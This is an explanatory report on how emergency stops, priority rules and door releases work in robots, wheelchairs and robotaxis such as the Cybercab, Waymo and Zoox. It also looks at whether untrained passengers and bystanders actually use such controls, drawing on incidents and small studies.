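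With those values, the robot loses as many heartbeats as before, but in bursts that average just under three heartbeats. A burst begins about every 14 seconds and has a 0.65², or 42%, chance of lasting at least three heartbeats, so the robot stops needlessly about every 34 seconds.

| Missed heartbeats before stopping | Distance to a halt if the link fails | Time between needless stops, independent losses | Time between needless stops, losses in bursts |
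|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 m | 14 hours | 34 seconds |
| 5 | 1.09 m | 16 years | 80 seconds |
| 20 | 2.21 m | Practically never | 14 hours |

Under bursts, the robot has to tolerate a full second of silence to get back to one needless stop in 14 hours, and its stopping distance more than doubles. The exact figures depend on settings taken from a network emulator, not from measurements of a real radio path, but bursts like these do occur on real networks. *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) reports a six-day test in a factory full of robotic cells and sparking welding guns. One channel lost only 0.026% of its messages. If losses at that rate were independent, the robot in the example, set to stop after three missed messages in a row, would stop needlessly about once in 90 years. Yet the longest delay on the channel exceeded 2.9 seconds,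 long enough to stop the robot at any setting in the table.

Sending heartbeats more often helps less than it seems to, because a 200-millisecond outage blocks every message sent during it. Wireless control panels for factory machines send a heartbeat every 4 to 8 milliseconds and usually allow less than 30 milliseconds of silence, according to *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018). A machine moving at 1.5 m/s travels only 4.5 cm in 30 milliseconds.

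A second radio channel helps if the two fail at different times, but in the factory test the network's own management software sometimes disturbed both at once. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) found Wi-Fi 6 faster on average than a private 5G network, but suggests 5G for safety functions because its delays stay within a limit, which should mean fewer needless stops. Its tests did not include heavy traffic or many devices. Handovers between access points are another risk. Ding and colleagues avoided them by keeping their robot within reach of one access point. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes a portable stop button that keeps working as its user walks between wireless cells.

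The robot can also slow down before it stops. If it brakes to 0.5 m/s after three misses and halts only after 20, it needs about 1.11 m to stop when the link has really failed, half the distance in the table's last row. It still stops needlessly only once in 14 hours, but it slows down briefly about twice a minute. If the speed control fails, the distance goes back to 2.21 m, so people should still keep that far away.

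### Who outranks whom

A reliable stop still leaves the question of what happens when a passenger's command conflicts with a remote employee's. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, settle this in advance for a wheelchair that a distant helper drives by camera. Their order of authority, from highest to lowest, is:

1. The emergency stop button, within reach of the occupant or an attendant.
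2. A safety monitor, which stops the chair if its laser scanner detects an obstacle within 50 cm in the direction of travel.
3. The occupant's joystick.
4. The remote operator.

The safety monitor can stop the chair but can never start or steer it. A fault in the monitor would probably cause a needless stop or a missed obstacle, but it couldn't drive the chair into the road. A command to stop overrides any command to move, and the person in the chair overrides the person watching it on a screen. A robotaxi company could adopt both rules, with exceptions for places such as level crossings, where stopping is dangerous.

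Because the monitor overrides the joystick, an occupant might be unable to move the chair at all in a small lift with walls less than 50 cm away in front and behind. In the researchers' tests, a trial detector with a longer range of 1.10 m responded in all 1,878 scans with a test object in front of it, but also in all 147 scans without one, because walls and furniture were in view. The scanner also covers only one horizontal plane, so the monitor would not stop the chair at the top of a staircase.

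The chair acts on the remote operator's commands only while they are recent. The design calls for a heartbeat signal ten times a second. After 500 milliseconds without one, a separate safety microcontroller commands zero speed, and after 1,500 milliseconds it applies the brake. At the intended top speed of 2 km/h, the chair travels about 28 cm before the microcontroller commands zero speed. To drive again, the operator has to open a new session, then release and re-engage a dead-man's switch, a control that permits motion only while somebody holds it. This prevents a command sent before the break from moving the chair.

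Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype has no hardwired power cut that works without the safety microcontroller. The emergency stop button bypasses the main computer and the network, but it only sends a signal to that chip. If the chip freezes with its motor output switched on, the button does nothing, even though it has top priority. The researchers say a finished chair would need an external watchdog and a motor supply that switches off by default. They have specified most of the responses to faults but not yet tested them, and the prototype is a small chassis with hobby motors.

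### Two stops through one relay

OpenPodcar2, the converted mobility scooter, can carry a person at up to 15 km/h, and it has the hardwired power cutoff that the wheelchair lacks. The experimenter holds a dead-man's handle on a cable while seated or walking nearby. Letting go opens a relay that cuts power to the drive motor, and the motor's brake engages when the current stops. The handle works without the driving software or the control board's firmware. A separate software stop responds when the software's network fails, and can bring the vehicle to a gentler halt as long as the electronics still work.

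The build instructions route both stops through the same power relay, which has one contact in the motor's supply, so the two are not independent. If that contact welds shut, neither stop can cut the power. The motor driver might still respond to a command for zero speed, but the handle is meant for cases when it doesn't. A second contactor in series, with monitoring on both, would cover a welded contact.

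Somebody also has to hold the handle, so it won't work for a vehicle with no attendant. A delivery depot has people around but nobody assigned to each vehicle. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) describes a depot plan with stop buttons wherever people walk. Each button stops all vehicles within 10 m, so a worker doesn't have to work out which van is malfunctioning or reach it.

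A stop command with a fixed radius misses vehicles just outside it. At 15 mph (6.7 m/s), a van 12 m away when the worker presses the button would reach the worker in 1.8 seconds. Unless the system also keeps vehicles from entering the radius, the worker's safety depends on the van's own emergency braking.

Pandey and colleagues assign the emergency stop to the depot's central system because only that system knows where all the vehicles are. For fast vehicles among unrestricted pedestrians, they rate the stop at level C on a car-industry scale from A to D, one of the strictest ratings in their analysis. But the stop command then has to pass through the central computer and the radio link, either of which may have failed.

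A van that loses its link stops by itself only after three seconds. At 15 mph it covers about 20 m in that time, plus the braking distance. The researchers justify the three seconds by wrongly giving the distance as 10 m, which matches the range of the van's sensors. A half-second limit would reduce the 20 m to 3.4 m but cause more needless stops. The depot could then wire its buttons directly to the radio transmitters, so that pressing one cuts off the heartbeat signals and halts every van in range without the central computer. That would stop far more than the vans within 10 m, but at depot speeds a few minutes' standstill does little harm.

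## Giving passengers a way to stop the ride and get out

Unlike a depot worker, who can stop a van and walk away, a robotaxi passenger needs to stop the vehicle and then get out of it, and may have to do so while the danger continues. Makers have divided these two tasks quite differently among touchscreens, ceiling buttons, door handles and phone calls.

### Three stop controls in the Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't brake manually. Tesla's *Rider Guide* (4 September 2026) describes three ways to end a ride early.

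The mildest option is Pull Over, on the touchscreen and in the phone app. The car stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway. A physical STOP button on the ceiling, between the dome lights, also requests a pull-over, then ends the ride and connects the passenger to Tesla's support staff. Despite its label, this button is not an emergency stop as ISO defines the term.

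Passengers can also stop the car with the door lever. A light pull opens the door electrically when the car is parked but does nothing during a ride. Pulling the lever all the way up unlatches the door mechanically, ends the trip and makes the car stop in its lane, though Tesla warns that at high speed the car might pull over instead. Tesla reserves the full pull for imminent danger, a car that has not stopped after a pull-over request, or a car without power.

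A car travelling at 45 km/h (12.5 m/s) and braking at 3 m/s² could stop in its lane in about 4 seconds and 26 m. If the nearest free kerb is 150 m ahead, pulling over would take about 14 seconds. The extra ten seconds hardly matter to a passenger who feels sick, and they let the car stop outside the traffic, but the delay is dangerous if the car is heading for a crowd that its sensors have missed. The passenger in the flooded street would also need the lever, because a driving system that misclassifies the water as wet road might respond to a pull-over request by parking under the bridge.

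Tesla gives conflicting advice about the STOP button. Its cabin overview reserves the button for emergencies, but its emergency instructions list it as an option when the situation is "not immediately dangerous". Pressing STOP over a minor problem does little harm, since the car only pulls over. But a passenger in real danger may press it and lose several seconds before realising that they needed the door lever. Engadget's passenger guide, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, mentions Pull Over and STOP in the Cybercab but not the lever.

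Tying the fastest stop to the door makes some sense, because the car ought to stop if a passenger is trying to jump out. But a passenger who only wants the car to stop has to unlatch the door while the car is moving. A STOP button that halted the car in its lane with the doors shut would avoid this. It would also be easier to press by mistake or as a prank, and the driver behind might hit the car, which may be why Tesla put the in-lane stop on a lever that takes a firm pull.

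Tesla doesn't say whether the lever has its own connection to the brakes. The warning about high speeds suggests that software still controls the car's response, so the lever may not stop a car whose driving system has frozen.

Getting out can also be hazardous or difficult. If the car has no power and its windows are fully closed, the window may shatter when the passenger pulls the lever, so Tesla tells passengers to turn their heads away. The doors swing outwards and upwards, and they may be heavy if the car has no power or the struts are damaged. The passenger then has to hold the door up while climbing out, which may be too hard for somebody with weak arms or a broken wrist. The windows are a poor alternative exit because they don't open fully.

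A Cybercab passenger therefore has to know whether the car is moving, whether it has power and whether the danger can wait for a kerb:

- To end the ride for an ordinary reason, touch Pull Over.
- In immediate danger, or if the car ignores a pull-over request, pull the lever all the way up. Stay seated until the car stops, unless staying is clearly worse.
- If the car has stopped and has power, open the door from the touchscreen or with a light pull.
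- If the power is off, turn away from the window, pull the lever all the way up, then push the door open and hold it.

### What Waymo and Zoox provide

Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but passengers may not touch them. Waymo's *In-car features* allows passengers to use the screens and the seat and window controls. To end a ride early, they tap "Pull over" in the app or under the cabin preferences on the car's screen. The car looks for a safe spot, and the passenger can cancel the request.

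This failed at first for a rider named Mike Johns, whose car kept circling a car park while he was trying to catch a flight. According to Torque News, citing a CBS report, the support agent said she couldn't make the car pull over and asked him to use the app, which didn't work either. The agent got the car under control after a few minutes. This is one rider's account, but an emergency stop is meant for this kind of failure, and Waymo's page for riders lists no stronger control than Pull over.

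To get out of a stopped Waymo, a passenger pulls the inside handle once to unlock the door and again to open it. The company explained this to The Daily Dot after a group of riders complained that the car would not let them out. The riders said they were on a highway. Waymo said the riders had asked the car to pull over, that it had stopped beside a 30 mph road with a pavement, and that they could have left at any time. Futurism's *Pump the Brakes* describes a screen that told them to exit while a recorded voice announced each approaching vehicle. Both accounts could be honest, because a passenger who pulls once and finds the door still shut may reasonably conclude that the car has locked them in. Experiments would be needed to show how often new passengers make that mistake.

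Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs a purpose-built vehicle with two rows of seats that face each other. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), when a passenger presses Pull Over on the touchscreen, support staff call to confirm the request, and the vehicle then stops at the earliest safe opportunity. The Emergency Call Button above each row also calls Zoox's staff, not 911, and may take a moment to connect. Staff can then have the vehicle pull over, call emergency services, or do both.

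Zoox also tells passengers to try opening the doors with the touchscreen first in an emergency, then to call support. They should use the Emergency Door Handle only if staff tell them to leave immediately or if they can't reach anyone. Each row has one handle, beside the window, and the passenger pulls it while pushing the door outwards. Asking staff first is sensible on a busy road, where a passenger might step out in front of a lorry, but trying the touchscreen and calling support both delay escape from a cabin filling with smoke.

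The table compares the controls. "Probably" marks an inference from how the control works, where the company doesn't state it.

| Vehicle | Control | What it does | Needs the car's power? | Needs the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercab | Pull Over, on screen | Asks the car to stop at the roadside | Yes | Not stated |
| Cybercab | Pull Over, in the app | Makes the same request by phone | Yes | Probably |
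| Cybercab | STOP button | Requests a pull-over, ends the ride and calls support | Probably | Yes for the call; not stated for the stop |
| Cybercab | Door lever, light pull | Opens the door of a parked car | Yes | Probably not |
| Cybercab | Door lever, full pull | Unlatches the door; a moving car stops in its lane or may pull over | No for the door; probably for the stop | No for the door; not stated for the stop |
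| Waymo | Pull over, on screen or in the app | Asks the car to find a safe stopping place | Yes | Probably in the app; not stated on screen |
| Waymo | Support, on screen or in the app | Calls staff | Yes on screen | Yes |
| Waymo | Inside door handle, two pulls | Unlocks and then opens the door | Not stated | Probably not |
| Zoox | Pull Over, on screen | Stops the vehicle when safe, after staff confirm | Yes | Probably |
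| Zoox | Emergency Call Button | Calls staff, who can have the vehicle pull over | Yes | Yes |
| Zoox | Emergency Door Handle | Opens the doors by hand | Probably not | No |

Backup power keeps more of these controls working after a fault. EVmagz reports that Zoox's vehicle has two batteries, so it can still pull over, turn on its hazard lights and open its doors if one battery or power converter fails. A severe crash could disable both batteries, and passengers would then depend on the handle.

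### Electric latches and hidden releases

In an older car, the inside handle pulls a cable or rod that frees the latch. In an ordinary electric car with electric latches, the passenger presses a button and a small motor frees the latch. The motor usually runs on the car's 12-volt supply, so a crash that cuts this supply can leave the doors shut while the large battery that drives the car burns. The maker therefore has to add a mechanical release.

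Mechanical door releases are often hard to find. In Teslas with electric door buttons, the front release is on the armrest ahead of the window switches, according to Safe Ride News' *Mechanical Access to Door Buttons* (2026). Rear passengers in newer Model 3 and Model Y cars have to remove a cover inside the door pocket and pull a cord. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a decision by America's road-safety regulator, confirms that the 2022 Model 3 has no mechanical release for its rear doors.

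At least 15 people have died in crashes in which Tesla doors could not open, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026). Some of them may have died even if the doors had opened.

One of the clearest cases is a Cybertruck that hit a tree and caught fire in Piedmont, California, in November 2024. The Spokesman-Review's *A friend tried to save them from a burning Cybertruck in California* reports that police blamed the crash on speed, alcohol and drugs, but autopsies found that the three people who died were killed by smoke inhalation, not the impact. A friend who had been following could not open the doors, so he broke a front window with a branch and pulled one person out. He then grabbed the arm of one of the two people in the back, but she retreated from the fire, and he could not get either of them out. The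 mechanical release for the rear doors was a cable under a rubber mat in the door pocket. One family has sued, blaming the door design for their son's death, but no court has yet decided the claim.

A power failure can also stop people outside the car from opening the doors. The Spokesman-Review reports that in September 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 174,000 Model Y cars from the 2021 model year, after nine complaints that the outside handles had stopped working when the low-voltage supply failed. Most of the complaints came from parents who had got out and could not reopen a door to reach a child in the back. Four owners broke a window. A mechanical release inside the car would not have been enough, because a small child can't be expected to find or pull it.

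In July 2026, NHTSA denied a separate petition to investigate the 2022 Model 3. The petitioner had escaped a burning car by climbing into the back and out through a rear window. NHTSA had found only one complaint about a concealed release among about 179,000 cars, and it preferred to begin work on a rule for all carmakers. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that the release is easy to use, because people who die looking for it can't file one and most owners never need it.

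In August 2026, nine carmakers announced recalls of about 4.3 million vehicles in China, nearly 3 million of them Teslas, because passengers might struggle to find or use the emergency releases, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026). Huang (2026) explains in *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* that the releases were similar in colour to the trim around them.

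Tesla's remedy in China is a warning label and a software update that lowers the windows after a collision. Labels are cheap and worth adding, but nobody can read one in thick smoke. Open windows give passengers another way out and rescuers a way in, if the power lasts long enough after the impact to lower them.

Tesla has also said it is redesigning its handles so that one motion works both the electronic and the manual release, according to Electrek. The Cybercab's lever follows the same idea. A passenger who pulls gently and gets no response will probably pull harder, which works the mechanical release even if they didn't know it existed. This is much better than having to find a cable under a mat. But a passenger who pulls too hard at the end of an ordinary ride may damage the window or trim.

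Even when the release works perfectly, it frees only the latch, and water outside can still make the door hard to open. Suppose floodwater stands 50 cm above the bottom of an ordinary hinged door that is 1 m wide, and the cabin is still dry. The water presses on the door with about 1,230 newtons (half the density of water × gravity × depth squared × width). A passenger pushing at the edge farthest from the hinge would need about half that force, or 610 newtons, which is roughly what it takes to lift 62 kg. At a depth of 10 cm, the passenger would need only about 25 newtons. The passenger in the flooded street should therefore get out as soon as the car stops, while the water is shallow.

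### When the danger is outside the car

Getting out quickly is right in a fire or a flood but may be a mistake when somebody outside is trying to get in. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stopped a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, adds that a police report supported Fulop's account.

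The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff stayed on the phone but would not direct the car away while somebody stood nearby, and said the passengers would be all right with the doors locked. The attack lasted about six minutes, until bystanders began cheering the man on. This distracted him, and he moved away, so the car could drive off. The police arrived shortly afterwards.

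Fulop later objected to being "trapped", but he stayed inside because he judged it unsafe to get out and run, not because of the locks, which the man was trying to open. A taxi driver would have driven away, but the passengers could not make the car do so. A door that opens easily from inside and stays locked from outside works reasonably well for both letting passengers out and keeping attackers out. Moving the car to protect the passengers is harder to reconcile with protecting the person standing in front of it.

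Some passengers have preferred the car's caution. In Los Angeles, five men on electric bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, banged on the windows and told him to open up. They left after about five minutes. He told the newspaper he had felt safe because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and because the car's cameras were recording the men.

Locked doors are less reassuring to a passenger once the windows are broken. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which summarises a San Francisco Chronicle report, describes an attack on a Waymo in May 2026 while Sherman Watson was inside. One man grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed where it was. Two men smashed its windows and climbed on it. Support staff declined Watson's request to move the car. He reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life.

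These cases show that an attacker can hold a car in place, but not how often this happens. Waymo, which gave 15 million rides in 2025, calls the January attack rare, but short incidents that frighten a passenger may go unreported.

At least in 2024, Waymo advised passengers who were threatened to call 911 and warned that the car might stay put until the police arrived. Waymo could also speak to people outside the car through a loudspeaker. Riders can also change their destination or add a stop, according to the company's statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, but none of these options moves a car with somebody standing in front of it. Jalopnik says Waymo won't let passengers direct the car because they could order it to do something illegal.

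A car creeping away at walking pace would not help much, because the attacker could keep up on foot. If he can run at 6 m/s, a car accelerating at 2 m/s² needs 3 seconds and 9 m of clear road to match his speed, and by then it is moving fast enough to injure anyone it hits. The car could reverse with little risk to him if he is standing in front and the road behind is empty, but if he is holding the bumper, as in May, moving off could drag him under the car.

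Driving at a person who is only blocking the way is hard to defend, even if that person is threatening. But a rule against moving whenever anyone is nearby protects attackers when the car could leave without touching them. Remote staff could authorise a retreat if the sensors show a clear path and nobody in contact with the car. They would need to respond quickly and see all round the vehicle, and Waymo has not published evidence on whether they could do this reliably.

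InsideEVs reports that a Waymo won't drive off if a door is even ajar. A passenger who opens a door to run and then changes their mind has to shut it before the car can leave, and an attacker can immobilise the car by forcing a door open. The rule is still right for ordinary trips, because driving off with a door open could throw somebody out, and the car can't easily distinguish a passenger stepping out from an attacker holding the door.

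### A button that lands an aircraft

Some small aircraft have a simpler control for untrained passengers. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button that starts Garmin's Emergency Autoland. The system chooses an airport based on the weather, fuel and runway length, and reports its actions to air traffic control. It then flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine, while spoken and on-screen messages keep the passengers informed.

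The automatic landing system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025 near Denver. A Beechcraft King Air carrying only two pilots lost cabin pressure, and the system switched itself on. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system in control while they monitored it. The landing is good evidence that the automation works outside tests, but it does not show whether a frightened passenger would find and press the button.

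Autoland needs only one button because the right response is always to land at a suitable airport. People in an aircraft can't stop at once or get out, but people in a car can, so they may have to choose between stopping immediately and stopping somewhere better. Autoland also takes over when the human pilot has failed, whereas a robotaxi passenger may want to stop because the automation has failed. The closest equivalent in a car is Pull Over, which depends on the same driving system that may be at fault.

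Robotaxi makers could still copy the way a single press triggers several actions. The car could choose a place to stop, call staff, announce where it will stop, and then unlock the door on the safer side and tell passengers which door it is. If the driving system is faulty, the passenger would need a second control, wired separately to the brakes.

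## Whether untrained people will use the controls

A stop control with its own connection to the brakes does nothing until somebody uses it, and that person may never have ridden in a driverless car before. The passenger in the flooded street would have to get through six steps:

1. Notice the danger. She has to look up from her phone and realise that the water under the bridge is deep.
2. Know that a control exists. Ordinary taxis don't give passengers a way to stop the car, so the idea may not occur to her.
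3. Find it. It may be on the ceiling, on the door or behind a menu on the screen.
4. Judge that she may use it. She may fear a fine, a collision from behind or looking foolish.
5. Reach it. A seat belt or a short arm may be enough to prevent that.
6. Work it. She has to press or pull in the right way, and hard enough.

Suppose 90% of passengers succeed at each step. Then 0.9⁶, or about 53%, stop the car, even though no single step looks badly designed.

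That multiplication is exact if each 90% is a share of the people who completed the steps before it. If each 90% is instead a share of all the passengers, the overall figure could lie anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 40% if a different tenth of the passengers fail at each step, and 90% if the same tenth fail at all six. Failures probably cluster, because a passenger who is drunk or can't read the labels is likely to fail at several steps. Smoke, by contrast, makes several steps harder for everybody.

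When one step fails far more often than the others, improving that step can help more than perfecting all the rest. Suppose only 20% of passengers know that a control exists, and 90% succeed at each of the other five steps. About 12% would then stop the car. Perfecting the other five steps would raise that to 20%, while raising awareness of the control to 90% would raise it to 53%. Designers therefore need to know which step fails most often, but there is little research on this.

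### Passengers with a stop button

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that put untrained passengers in a driverless vehicle, let something go wrong and counted how many stopped the vehicle. Such an experiment is hard to stage. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), an industry draft, gives a cabin fire, a threat of violence between passengers and a hazard outside as reasons for an immediate stop. Researchers can't expose volunteers to a real fire, and if they announce a drill, the experiment no longer tests whether volunteers would notice the emergency themselves.

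*Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) is the largest relevant study. It covered 119 people who rode a small shuttle on an office campus in Berlin. The shuttle never exceeded 13 km/h, and a safety steward rode along disguised as a note-taker so that passengers would feel they were on their own. Passengers pressed the emergency button on 28 of the 62 rides (45%).

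That rate is weak evidence of what people would do in an emergency. The researchers had told passengers that they could press the button, and those who did said they wanted to see how the shuttle would react. This removed most of the six steps, including noticing a danger, because there was none. Many of the passengers also came from earlier car-sharing and electric-car projects or from a meetup group about automated vehicles, so they were probably more curious than most people. The study suggests that people will readily press a stop button when they know about it, have permission and expect no harm.

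*Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers* (Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in Salzburg in which 16 people rode a shuttle with no steward on a closed 150-metre track. The researchers told passengers about the emergency button beforehand. On one ride, an actor played loud music, stood too close and waved his arms. On another, the shuttle stopped abruptly, and if nobody called the control room, an announcement about a technical problem followed after a minute.

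The Salzburg team measured how safe passengers felt but not whether they would stop the vehicle. Passengers rated every ride "safe" or "very safe", which is unsurprising for volunteers on an empty test track. But after the unexpected stop, all of them wanted to be able to contact someone in the control room. That supports connecting a stop button to a voice line, as the Cybercab does, because passengers who hear nothing may try to get out in traffic.

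*A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis* (2020) describes a South Korean field test in which passengers had one button to halt the car and another to call a service representative. A human driver hidden behind an opaque partition drove the car. The researchers told passengers that a technician was on board for emergencies, which gave worried passengers a good reason to wait for the technician to act. Passengers in such a test would probably press the buttons less often than passengers in a car with no staff on board.

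Outside experiments, people may not even find the button. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that cars run by the Chinese company Pony.ai had an inconspicuous SOS button above the front passenger seat, and that the researchers found nothing in the car that explained it. One participant had looked for an emergency control without finding one, and described entering a phone number, tapping to start the trip and setting off without any instructions for emergencies.

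Written instructions may not be enough to get untrained people to use an override. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a driving-simulator study in which 32 people experienced phantom braking, where the emergency braking system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. They could have overridden it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of them failed to. Half of the 32 had received information like that in a real car's manual, and at least nine of these 16 must have failed, even if everyone in the other half did. A passenger with an unfamiliar lever is unlikely to do better than these people, who were in the driver's seat with a familiar pedal under their foot.

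### The door in Austin

The evidence on unfamiliar door releases comes from crashes and complaints. No published trial seems to have timed novices looking for a release. Releases differ by manufacturer, model, year and seat, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Know how to open doors during electric vehicle crash*, so experience with one car may not help in another.

Riders in Austin complained that a Waymo would not let them out. One of them, Becky Navarro, said the car unlocked only after she threatened to go live on TikTok, according to IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*. Waymo said the riders could have left at any time and that its staff never unlocked the door remotely.

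The two-pull handle could explain why the threat seemed to work. If a passenger pulled once, gave up, argued with the support agent and then pulled again, the second pull would have opened the door, and the passengers could easily have credited the threat. The car's record of handle pulls and door positions might show whether this happened, but Waymo's statement did not include that data.

If Waymo's explanation is correct, the problem was the handle rather than the lock. The passengers wanted to get out and had hold of the right control, but they still failed at the last step, even with a screen telling them to exit and a support agent on the line. A handle that opened the door on a single pull when the car was stopped would remove the problem. However, the extra pull briefly protects a passenger beside moving traffic or a child playing with the handle. A spoken "pull again to open" after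 the first pull would keep that protection and cost almost nothing.

### Why bystanders walk past

An escalator's stop button is about as simple as an override can be, and people still fail to use it. Perez recounts that Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, many on the adjacent stairs. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

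Suppose 40 riders passed and each independently had a 10% chance of pressing the button. The chance that none would press it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. So either the chance per rider was far below 10%, or the riders influenced one another. A person who sees others walk past may conclude that the man is drunk, or that somebody has already called for help.

Indifference can't be the whole explanation, because two riders tried to free him by hand but apparently did not think of stopping the machine. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. That study covered conflicts between people, so bystanders could intervene without having to remember a stop button.

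After McCluskey's death, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority ran a campaign to remind riders to press the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second rider, and this time somebody used the stop within about two minutes.

The campaign may well have helped, but two cases can't prove it. If one accident would have ended with a quick stop and the other with a slow one regardless of the campaign, there was an even chance that the quick one would come second. The accidents could also have differed in many other ways, such as how many people were nearby and whether the trapped rider could shout. Newspaper coverage of the death may have taught riders about the button. If a station employee pressed it, they would have known about it without the campaign. Better evidence would come from comparing stop times for every entrapment across the network, before and after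 the campaign, with those in a city that ran none.

Bystanders beside a robot have even less information, because they may not know how it normally behaves. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) describes a man asking a dancing robot in a public place to stop. The robot kept dancing, then told him he only had to say "stop dancing". When he did, it answered that it couldn't, because it wasn't dancing. The man and the two people behind him laughed. Laughing was reasonable because the robot was harmless, but people might also laugh through the first seconds of a dangerous fault. The exchange also shows that a voice command can fail even when someone says exactly the words they were told to say.

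People also doubt whether they should touch a robot. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), seven participants hesitated to help a stuck urban robot because they felt they lacked the expertise, and five moved away from it or avoided it. Some thought that helping was a job for professionals. People would probably be more reluctant to stop a moving robot, since that takes more courage than helping a stuck one.

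Published trials with robots have not tested whether strangers will stop a robot unprompted. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), hidden researchers steered a robot into staged difficulties in public, but passers-by could only help it continue. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants switched off a robot arm, but the researcher had asked them to press the switch beside them, giving overheating as the reason. They therefore knew that a control existed, where it was and that they were allowed to use it.

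Even somebody with no other task can find the timing difficult. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes dance workshops in which one person watched a robot arm with her hand over a red button while a dancer moved beside it. She pressed the button when the arm came close to the dancer's thigh, then apologized. A participant with a good deal of practice still found it hard to foresee what the arm might do. The woman who apologized had the job of pressing the button and had probably pressed it correctly, yet she still seemed to feel that she had interrupted something. A stranger in the street would have much more reason to hesitate.

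### A pause instead of a stop

Herrmann starts from that reluctance when he argues for "intervenability", his term for building in milder interventions after which the automation resumes. He argues that people avoid emergency stops because the interruption is costly and the restart is slow, so they let a process they doubt keep running or find a way around it.

His main example is the brake assistant in lorries. When a car cuts in from a slip road, the assistant may brake needlessly, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would prevent the needless braking without leaving the lorry unprotected indefinitely.

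Herrmann derives his categories of intervention by analysis and reports no experiment on whether people use mild controls more readily. Aviation offers some indirect evidence that they do. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. Pilots know how to break off a landing, so a lack of knowledge or access can't explain why they continue the other 97%. Breaking off takes time and fuel, and most such landings presumably end well, so pilots learn to continue.

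A robotaxi passenger who stops the car might end up standing at the roadside at midnight, waiting for another one. A "wait" control could make this less likely by stopping the car at the next reasonable place, keeping the trip open and letting the passenger resume with a tap. A passenger who is unsure whether the water ahead is deep might well press "wait" but be reluctant to press a red emergency stop button.

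After a passenger uses the mild control, a robotaxi should stay stopped, as it would after an emergency stop, until the passenger or a remote employee ends the pause, because the car's own movement may be the danger. In the lorry example, the brake assistant can safely come back on automatically because the danger is driving without it.

Adding a pause control also gives passengers another decision to make. Suppose passengers succeed at each of five of the six steps 90% of the time, but only half are willing to use a control that ends the ride. About 30% then stop the car. If a pause, as a milder control, raises willingness to 80%, but one passenger in ten picks the wrong control for the danger, about 43% succeed. If 90% were already willing to end the ride, about 53% would succeed without a pause. Adding one would not raise that figure even if it made everyone willing, because one in ten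 would still pick the wrong control. A pause is therefore worth adding if reluctance is the main obstacle, but nobody has measured whether it is in robotaxis.

The Cybercab's passengers already have to choose between a pull-over button, a ceiling button and a door lever. A frightened passenger would be better off with one button that does more the longer or more often they press it. One press could pause the ride and open a line to staff, and a second could bring the car to a firm stop that needs a deliberate reset. People in a panic tend to press repeatedly, so a further press must never cancel the stop. *Expectations of Emergency Communication Systems in Autonomous Bus Shuttles* reports that people preferred an audio call for a fire or a medical emergency, but an SOS button for a robbery, probably because it doesn't draw attention. Those preferences might lead designers to add more controls,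 but people gave them in a questionnaire, with time to think.

### Passengers who cannot act

All six steps require the passenger to be awake. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on a six-minute ride home. A remote employee tried repeatedly to wake him through the loudspeakers, then called 911. Firefighters woke him nearly an hour after the trip ended.

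Austin's emergency services recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials say San Francisco had 250 incidents in 2025, but San Francisco has not released figures. If the remote employee can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack and commit crews who may be needed elsewhere.

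Although the hospital rate is low, waiting longer before calling would endanger the few passengers who are ill. Kasendar's hour would have been far too long for somebody whose heart had stopped. It makes more sense to rule out healthy sleepers sooner, with bright lights, a loud alarm or a vibrating seat.

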